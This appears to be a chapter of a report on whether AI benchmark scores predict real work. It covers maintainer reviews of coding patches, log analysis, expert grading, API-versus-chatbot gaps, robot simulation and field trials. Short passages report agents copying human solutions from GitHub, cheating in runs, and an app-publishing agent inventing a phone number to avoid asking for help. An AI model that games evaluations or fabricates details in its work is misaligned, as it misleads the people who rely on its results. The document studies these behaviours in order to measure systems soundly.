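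Four patches are too few to estimate a merge rate. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a random sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about 6% of the time. The faults still suggest a reason for the gap. Passing patches had fewer errors than failing ones in their core function, which the tests examine, but nearly as many faults of other kinds.

The passing patches were still useful. METR's researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one ready to merge, about a third of the time maintainers had spent on a whole task. Both projects also have stricter standards for documentation and formatting than many others. The pilot lacked the usual precautions, since METR's own staff reviewed the patches, knew that an agent had written them, and had no human patches for comparison.

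### Four maintainers and three projects

METR's larger study, from March 2026, added those precautions. METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues, along with 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The AI patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR told them that some patches were by people, but not which ones.

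The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. The checker accepts all the human patches, so its scores need no adjustment.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their checker scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Together, the two gaps imply the following averages.

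| | Checker | Maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted for human patches | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

The adjustment treats the maintainers as a checker that rejects 32% of good patches (m = 0.32) and accepts no bad ones (f = 0). If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would adjust to (0.34 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.32 − 0.10), or 41%, instead of 50%. The adjusted figure may therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches and accepted them more readily.

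### A firm gap and an uncertain trend

There is clearly a gap, but its size is uncertain. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't account for this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 15 points using 54%, or about 29 points using 80%.

The gap also remained when METR relaxed the standard. Maintainers had rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their automatic scores.

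All three projects showed a gap: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the results can't show whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch the checker rejected. To test this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and is consistent with a true rate of up to 19%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tasks whose tests reject correct work, so METR may have counted some acceptable patches as failures and slightly overstated the gap.

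The evidence that acceptance is also growing more slowly than checker scores is much weaker. METR estimated that acceptance grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval includes zero. The estimated difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that led the field at release. On scikit-learn the estimate reversed, with acceptance growing faster than checker scores.

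The blog Entropic Thoughts refitted METR's data and found that a constant merge rate predicted the data better than a gently rising one. It concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, but five models are too few to support that. METR's breakdown of rejections also shows progress that the merge rate doesn't capture. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

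Maintainers' verdicts can also change how models compare. METR calculated 50% time horizons from both sets of verdicts, using the repair times that SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated.

| Model | Horizon by checker | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
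| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the checker but is tied for last by the maintainers, who found its code substantially lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code. The individual horizons are rough because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. METR considers only the large overall difference between the two columns to be robust.

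METR does not regard the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the faults. The review was somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't use continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on each change. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. Epoch AI has since upgraded the harness the agents ran in, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

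### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study with models released in 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks and set out what they would require before merging a solution. A patch that misses any requirement classed as a blocker scores zero. Other patches earn a weighted score for meeting further criteria.

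Tests check whether the code works, and an LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability. Tests can wrongly fail a solution over a function's name, as happened on pylint-4551, so a language model can adapt them to the names the solution uses. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. Before release, each task's author tries to pass with a bad solution and writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and should pass.

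In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Because each set contains the next, these figures understate the differences between levels. If the same settings produced all three scores, Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, 55% on the middle 50 and 13% on the hardest 50.

The blockers can be strict. One task was to write a function that prints warnings and use it in place of the existing code wherever a warning appears. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but the maintainer's blocker required the whole message to go through the function, because otherwise a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

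FrontierCode suggests that leading models in mid-2026 still often missed maintainers' requirements on hard tasks. Its scores come from a checker that maintainers helped to write, not from blind reviews of passing patches, so it doesn't measure the gap that METR measured. METR's 24.2 points therefore shouldn't be subtracted from a 2026 model's score.

### What the logs add

A maintainer sees the finished patch but not how the agent produced it. In METR's pilot, the agent sometimes found the human developer's solution on GitHub. METR noticed this when it checked the runs and excluded the affected ones, but a maintainer who saw only the patch might have accepted it.

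Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should routinely examine the log of each run, which records the agent's instructions, its actions and their results, and the final grading. They recommend deciding in advance what the analysis should establish, checking that the logs are complete enough for it, and having people validate the labels. The last step is to compare how often a behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. If agents cheat only in runs that fail anyway, for example, cheating has not raised the score.

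Kirgis and colleagues applied this method to 13 models' runs on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. LLM judges read the logs and stored answers without seeing the checker's verdicts, and decided whether each attempt deserved to pass. The researchers then examined the suspected tasks by hand and found faults in 25. Nine had stored answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

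Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent would pass five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Dropping tasks that agents almost never pass always raises the average, so the conclusion that τ-bench understated the agents' ability depends on the manual review that found those tasks faulty. A separate team had found many of the same problems.

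The logs also revealed weaknesses that did not appear in the scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores for passing a task five times in a row, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often. An airline choosing between them would learn more from that difference than from the scores.

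Reading logs takes a lot of work, and using an LLM judge to do it can bring back the errors the analysis was meant to find. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely can be more useful than additional runs. Humans still need to validate the judge's findings, because judges can miss violations, as Im's judge did with forbidden database changes.

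### Replacing the experts with a model

Expert review is hardest to avoid when a task has no single right answer. *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a sales forecast or a legal memo. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI and human work on 220 of the tasks without telling them which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. The models did best on tasks that take people under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The time people needed therefore tracked difficulty here, even without an automatic checker.

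This kind of grading is expensive. Each model produced three submissions per task, and three experts graded each submission, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 in wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000.

Patwardhan and colleagues also built a cheaper grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Graders who chose winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time, so the model's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts'. It agreed with the experts less on work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access.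 Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

GDPval-AA, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the same 220 tasks but has language models do all the grading. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of three judge models compares two AI submissions without knowing which models produced them. The results are converted to chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of the time. Automatic grading makes it practical to rank each new model soon after release.

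A GDPval-AA rating has a different meaning from a GDPval score, which compares a model with a professional. The systems-analysis.ru wiki page *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the June 2026 version set human work at about 1,000 points. Version 2.1 instead fixes the scale by giving one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1,600. One model's lead over another no longer shows whether a professional would prefer either model's work to a colleague's, or could use it at all. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had also dropped GDPval-AA from its main index.

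A model can replace experts more safely when the criteria are factual. On *MKA*, a benchmark of professional tasks, graders check details such as calculated values and required fields. *MKA* (2026) reports that its model grader agreed with experts on 96.2% of verdicts and that the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Agreement was far higher than on GDPval, but the model still disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as another expert did. Since the experts were nearly unanimous, most of those disagreements were probably the model's mistakes.

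Disagreement between automatic and expert scores is harder to interpret on open-ended business cases, because it may come from the LLM judge's errors or from real differences in taste. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.54 between an LLM judge's scores and experts' scores, close to the level of agreement among the experts themselves.

### Whether experts are a fair standard

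Experts disagree often enough that a single verdict is weak evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional. These experts preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of the new ratings, called it bad or catastrophic in around 29%, and judged it usable but worse than the professional's in the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total. Counting every loss as a failure would therefore understate how much of GPT-5's work people could use.

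Maintainers' decisions also depend on more than the quality of a patch. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand and concluded that merge outcomes reflect both an agent's ability and the way a project works. Reviewers sometimes improve a patch themselves before merging it, and some rejections have no recorded reason.

Maintainers also merge faulty patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make software faster. Only 18 succeeded, and 14 changed what the software did in ways their descriptions didn't mention. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent patches and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human patches. If 10% of human patches needed a fix, about 15% of agent patches would. The patches that later needed fixing looked almost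 the same as the others when maintainers merged them, so a stricter review might not have caught them.

Maintainers' standards can also change. METR expects that maintainers may review differently as agents write and review more of the code. Conventions meant to help human readers may also matter less. A maintainer might later accept a patch that was rejected in 2026, but the checker's verdict on it would stay the same. That stability is useful for tracking progress, while the maintainer's verdict is better evidence of whether the patch is useful now.

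Most designers can afford expert review only for a sample of attempts. They should sample attempts that the automatic scorer accepted at every level, since the share that experts would also accept may change with difficulty. If experts accept about half of 100 such attempts chosen at random from one level, the 95% interval is roughly 40% to 60%. That is precise enough to detect a gap as large as METR's, but not to distinguish two systems that differ by a few points.

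## Testing whether scores hold in less structured conditions

Even when experts review a system's patches, they are judging work on tasks that someone selected, described and packaged for a benchmark. Ordinary work has more messiness, meaning features that benchmarks tend to leave out, such as unclear goals, changing surroundings and mistakes with serious consequences. Researchers have five main ways to test whether scores transfer to such work, and the table lists them from most to least controlled.

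| Method | Held fixed | What varies | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messiness ratings | Models and general method of scoring | The tasks, in many ways at once | Whether success is lower on messier tasks of the same length |
| Paired versions | The task and the checker | One condition, such as the wording or the harness | The effect of that condition |
| Simulation against reality | The robot's control software and the task | Whether the robot is simulated or physical | Whether the simulator ranks systems correctly |
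| Field trials | The people and their kind of work | Whether they may use AI, decided at random | The effect of AI on their work |
| Open-world evaluations | The assignment | Almost everything else | That a system can do something at least once |

Conditions come closer to ordinary work further down the table, but it also gets harder to tell what caused a result.

### Rating the messiness of benchmark tasks

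Kwa and colleagues, who developed METR's time horizon, rated their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors. Two contractors and a researcher did the ratings, and a task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The factors include an environment that changes even if the agent does nothing, easily made mistakes that the agent can't undo, no ready way for the agent to check its answer, and a need to coordinate with others in real time.

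Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so comparing success rates on messy and clean tasks would mix the two effects. Kwa and colleagues predicted each task's success rate from its length, then compared its messiness score with the difference between the actual and predicted rates. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than length predicted. If two tasks each take people an hour and one has three more factors, agents would succeed about 24 points less often on the messier one. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain, although the tasks also differed in ways that nobody rated.

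Progress was about equally fast on messier and less messy tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, average success rose by 40 points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This suggests that the improvement was not limited to tidy problems.

However, even the messier group was tidy compared with most jobs. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending the line to a score of 15 would put success 96 percentage points below the average task, so the predicted success rate would be negative for any task that agents would otherwise pass less than 96% of the time. All the tasks were also scored automatically, so the ratings provide little evidence about work that no program can score.

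Kwa and colleagues add that their choice of factors was somewhat biased against the models of the time, because they picked features that seemed to affect agents' performance and that they expected to make tasks harder. A more neutral list might have shown a smaller penalty. They also expect adjustments based on these factors to work less well for models released long before or after the study, so 8.1 points is a poor estimate of the effect of messiness on the models of late 2026.

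### Two versions of one task

A paired test changes one condition and keeps everything else the same. For example, a designer could take the SWE-bench task sympy-22714 and replace its detailed bug report with a short message a user might type, such as "I can't create a point when evaluation is off. Please fix it." The code and tests would stay the same, so a lower pass rate would be due to the wording. But the short message must still contain everything the tests require, or some of the new failures will be false fails.

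Kwa and colleagues made a messier version of a task in which the solver searches folders of research papers for one fact. The original question names the report that contains the fact. In the messier version, the question doesn't name the report, the folders have random numbers as names, and the files have names such as "final" or "my_file".

People needed 24 minutes for the original and 53 minutes for the messier version, but OpenAI's model o1 passed 50% of its runs on the messier version and 34% on the original. The original question referred to the "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report". o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. In the messier version, it had no name to search for, so it looked more widely and found the right file more often.

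The 16-point difference may be partly chance. If Kwa and colleagues split their roughly one hundred runs evenly between the two versions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 35 points. The change more than doubled the time people needed, but there is no sign that it hurt o1. The tidier version may even have understated how well o1 could search.

### The same model behind different software

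Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API, a connection that lets a program send requests directly to a model. Most people use a chatbot website instead, where the provider adds hidden instructions and software. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. They asked each question five times by each route between March and May 2026. They opened a new chat for each question, turned off memory and web search where they could, and scored both sets of answers with the same software.

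Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website, and all seven systems showed a gap. The gap reached 28.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model simply sides with the person asking. Sometimes the website score was higher. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.5% through the API and 93.9% on the website, so the usual method of testing through the API understated the accuracy users would get.

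Wang and colleagues also compared how the seven systems ranked under each route, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a knowledge test where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. A ranking is therefore more likely to transfer when the systems' scores are far apart, though each correlation is based on only seven systems.

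To look for the cause, the researchers added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent from run to run as the website's, but hardly changed the gap in accuracy. The circulated instructions may have been incomplete or out of date. The providers may also have used different versions of a model for the API and the website, which Wang and colleagues could not check. The study shows that an API score can be wrong for the website, but not which part of the website causes the difference.

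The harness can affect scores far more than the route. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules a system has to discover by acting in them. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

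The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others, because they all then run on the same harness. That score would understate what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's features. The 99.9% score is closer to the best the model and its software can do together, but comparing it with another model's score on the standard harness would credit the model with the software's effect.

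### Exercises and real code

Security benchmarks often use exercises written to be solvable and easy to read. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that matters for attacks on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but in a way that makes a classifier mislabel it. Researchers have published many defences against such images. In AutoAdvExBench, an agent receives the code of a defence and has to alter 1,000 images, within a strict limit on each change, so that the defended classifier mislabels them. The agent succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original value.

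The benchmark has 51 defences that use the code researchers released and 24 from a self-study course. The course versions are based on published defences, with the code rewritten to be as simple as possible. The two sets don't contain matching versions of every defence, so some of the difference in results could come from the defences rather than the code.

| Model | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
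|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% (18 of 24) | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% (13 of 24) | 21% (11 of 51) |

The paper reports six successes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real defences in one place and nine in another. Even nine would be 18%, far below the 75% on the exercises. The older model did better on the exercises and the newer one on real code, so ranking them by their exercise scores would have given the wrong order for real work. This reversal is less certain than the large gap between exercises and real defences, because the two models differed by only a few defences in each set.

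Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages, which shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed. It first had to run the defence in a standard form, and did so for 31 of the 51 real defences. It then had to make the defence differentiable, so that it could calculate how each pixel affects the output, and succeeded for 22. A simple one-step attack worked on 13 and a longer attack on 11. Half of the 40 failures therefore came at the first stage, before the agent reached the mathematics of the attack.

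Old software caused many of the failures. The models broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Excluding those 16 would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 21% to 31%. The higher rate is a better measure of whether the model understands such attacks, but the lower one is more useful to someone who wants to attack old code.

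The models are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Carlini and colleagues also warn that research code is messier and less documented than the code that companies run, but much shorter, so agents might do better or worse on commercial software.

### Simulated and physical robots

Testing a robot takes time, and people have to reset the objects after each attempt. Simulation takes less time and labor, but it helps only if the results resemble those on a real robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments, to test whether they do. A policy is the software that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers took policies trained on data from real robots and ran each both in simulation and on a physical robot, for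 about 1,500 attempts.

In SIMPLER, Li and colleagues reduced two differences between the simulation and the real room that could mislead a policy, without trying to copy the room exactly. They replayed recorded commands and adjusted the simulated arm until it followed nearly the same path as the real one. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated scene and took surface textures from real images. They aimed to preserve the ranking of the policies, so that a developer could tell whether a change was an improvement even if the success rates were off.

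They used two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation, r, shows how close the results lie to a straight line. If policy i succeeds at rate Rᵢ on the real robot and Sᵢ in simulation, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²].

The other measure is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. If the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the violation for that pair is the difference between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation, so lower is better.

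The table gives an invented example with three policies and two simulators.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 50% |

Simulator 1 reverses B and C, whose real rates are 10 points apart. The largest violation is 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C, so its MMRV is 0.20/3, or 0.07. Simulator 2 reverses A and B, which are 40 points apart, so its MMRV is 0.80/3, or 0.27.

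To find r for simulator 1, we first subtract the average from each set of rates. The real rates differ from their average of 50% by −30, 10 and 20 points, and the simulated rates differ from their own average by −23.3, 16.7 and 6.7 points. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the results gives 1,000. The squared differences add up to 1,400 for the real rates and 867 for the simulated rates, so r is 1,000/√(1,400 × 867), or 0.91. For simulator 2, r is −0.09.

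Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 for both simulators because each reverses one pair of neighbours in the ranking. The correlation doesn't reflect that simulator 2's mistake is much worse. A developer who used simulator 1 to choose between B and C would pick B and lose 10 points of real success, while one who used simulator 2 to choose between A and B would lose 40.

Li and colleagues point out that r can change greatly when policies have similar real success rates, because small random differences then determine it. MMRV stays low in that case, even when the simulator ranks the policies wrongly. If three policies succeed on 68%, 70% and 71% of real attempts, MMRV can't exceed 0.03 even if the simulator reverses their order. A low MMRV is therefore good evidence for the simulator only when the policies' real success rates clearly differ. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real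 Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports both measures together with Spearman's correlation for similar reasons. A simulator can do well on all three measures without predicting success rates accurately. Simulator 1, for example, has a high r even though it understates the success of every policy.

In their own tests, Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between SIMPLER's results and those on real robots. A later study, *AutoEval* (2025), found the match less reliable. SIMPLER's results agreed well with real-robot results on some tasks, such as opening a drawer. But a policy called Open-π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink in simulation, even though it often succeeded on the real robot. A simulation's remaining flaws may affect some policies more than others, so good agreement for one policy doesn't guarantee it for another.

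*AutoEval* describes a way to automate tests on physical robots instead of using simulation. The automated tests produced results that closely matched those of tests run by people, and they cut the evaluators' time by more than 99%. However, they tested the policies only in scenes the researchers had set up.

### Trials with working developers

In a field trial, people do their normal work and researchers randomly decide when they may use AI. In METR's 2025 trial of developer productivity, 16 experienced programmers brought 246 issues from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each issue to be done with or without AI tools. Without random assignment, developers might use AI mostly on easy issues, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

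The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. A user's impression of a tool can therefore be as misleading as a benchmark score.

The trial measured how long a person took with a system's help, whereas a benchmark measures how often a system completes a task alone, so the trial doesn't prove that the benchmarks of the time were wrong. A person working with a system must also explain the task, wait for an answer and check it. Kwa and colleagues describe an experiment on METR's own code in which the software's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess each attempt by an agent.

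Suppose that an agent's attempt is good enough with probability p, that a maintainer would need t minutes to do the work alone, and that a failed attempt is useless. Trying the agent saves p × t minutes on average and takes 3.5 minutes of the maintainer's time, not counting the time needed to give instructions. To be worth trying, the agent has to succeed more than 70% of the time on a five-minute issue, but only about 6% of the time on an hour-long one. The simplest issue in METR's experiment took maintainers less than five minutes and required short comments in ten files, yet the models failed it in all 30 runs.

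Experienced developers also have less to gain than most people, since they already know the code. The trial's result therefore can't be applied to newcomers or to programmers working on unfamiliar projects.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

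The follow-up also had a selection problem, which grows as AI tools improve. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and others held back the issues for which they most wanted it. The remaining issues were probably those where AI helped least, so the trial may have understated the benefit. Random assignment could not correct for this because it applied only to the issues that developers submitted. METR concluded that the results were weak evidence about the size of the effect and set out to change the design.

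### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues describe a still less controlled method, which they call open-world evaluation, and have started a project named CRUX to carry out such evaluations regularly. They distinguish these from benchmarks along five dimensions:

- whether the system works with live users, services or platforms instead of a closed test environment
- whether the task has many connected steps and would take a person days or weeks
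- whether there are few enough tasks for researchers to examine each one closely
- whether people may step in when the system meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested
- whether the evaluators rely mainly on reading the logs instead of on a single score.

An evaluation doesn't need to meet all five criteria to count. Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, in a closed environment. Kapoor and colleagues still count this experiment because it was one long project that people could assist with and judge by its quality.

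In the first CRUX test, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The test focused less on the programming than on the steps around it, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy and completing Apple's forms. The agent had its own computer, an email account and a developer account. After two rehearsals, it built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

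People intervened five times. Four were unavoidable, because either Apple's rules required a person or the harness crashed. The fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details it had been given earlier. An unattended benchmark might have counted any of the five as a failure, even though only one was the agent's fault.

The logs also showed faults that were not apparent from Apple's approval. When the agent had to enter a telephone number in a form, it made one up. Kapoor and colleagues had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to do this instead of asking. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the App Store has formatting errors. Publication was the main criterion for success, so Apple's reviewers acted as a kind of checker, and they accepted an app with visible defects.

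Costs were just as hard to predict. Building and submitting the app cost $25, while checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975. Partway through the wait, the agent changed how it made these checks without being told to, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

One success is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts could still succeed on its first. The evaluation also has too few runs to rank models. Repeating it with a new agent a year later wouldn't solve this, since Apple's process may have changed and the agent might find an account of the first test online.

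Results are also harder to judge than in a benchmark. Anthropic's compiler project cost about $20,000, and Kapoor and colleagues report that some observers saw months of expert work compressed into days, while others saw a program that fell short of professional standards. Both could be right, because the project gave strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time but weaker evidence that the result was good enough to use. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend stating in advance what a success would prove, and recording every human intervention and the total cost.

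### Why a high correlation can mislead

Newer models usually score higher on benchmarks and do better at real work, so the two can rise together even if a benchmark doesn't help anyone choose between two models. This weakens a common defense of benchmarks, which is that models with higher scores also do better at real work.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a model's benchmark score is D + e₁ and its success at work is D + e₂. D depends only on the release date, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated features of the particular model. If D has a variance of 4 and each e has a variance of 1, the correlation between score and success is

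4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

Among models released on the same date, D is the same for all of them and the correlation is zero. A company choosing between two new models would therefore learn nothing from their scores, even though the correlation across all release dates looks like strong evidence for the benchmark.

In Kwa and colleagues' study of METR's time horizons, an exponential curve based only on release date explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. Almost anything else that grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, such as the size of data centres, would also correlate highly with them. Similarly, the matching rise in success on messier and less messy tasks shows that both improved over time, but not that a model that does better on the less messy tasks also does better on the messier ones.

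Other shared causes can inflate a correlation. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.7 between two models' success rates across tasks, partly because every model does worse on long tasks. When they adjusted for the success rate expected from each task's length, the average correlation fell to 0.38.

Combining results from several tasks can have a similar effect. *H2RBench* (2026), a robot benchmark, compares four methods on each task, which is too few for a stable rank correlation. It therefore calculates one correlation from 16 combinations of method and task. If some tasks are easy both in simulation and in reality, that correlation may be high even when simulated scores don't predict which method is best on any task. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV to measure ranking errors on individual tasks, which helps to reveal this problem.

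Adjusting for release date can also remove real evidence for the benchmark. Newer models may have both higher scores and better performance at work because they have more of the ability that the benchmark measures. The correlation across all models can't show whether this is the reason or whether scores and work performance rise over time for separate reasons.

### Tests that rule out a shared trend

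Comparing models released at about the same time removes most of the trend. If the ones with higher scores also do better at work, their release dates can't be the reason. But such models often have similar abilities, so random variation can hide the differences. Suppose two models succeed on 60% and 65% of a company's tasks. An evaluator would need to test each model on about 1,500 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones.

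Researchers can also compare improvements instead of levels. If a developer's new model gains 20 points on a useful benchmark and its next model gains five, the first should usually show the larger improvement at work. Two measures that each rise at a steady pace would not show this pattern.

The strongest evidence would come from predictions that researchers register before a new model goes into use. They would publish two predictions of its success rate at a particular kind of work, one based on its benchmark score and the other based only on its release date. For example, if the score-based prediction is 60%, the date-based prediction is 50%, and the model succeeds on 58% of tasks, the score-based prediction was more accurate. One such result could be luck, but a series of them across many models would be hard to explain just by scores and success rates both rising over time.

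Registering the prediction first also stops researchers from choosing whichever benchmark or measure of success agrees once the results are in. ADeLe's forecasts from rated demands partly met this standard, but only for models that had already been tested.

A prediction also has to specify the conditions of use, including the harness, how the model is accessed and how much help people may give. Otherwise, a wrong prediction could mean that the benchmark measured the wrong ability, or only that the model ran with different software.
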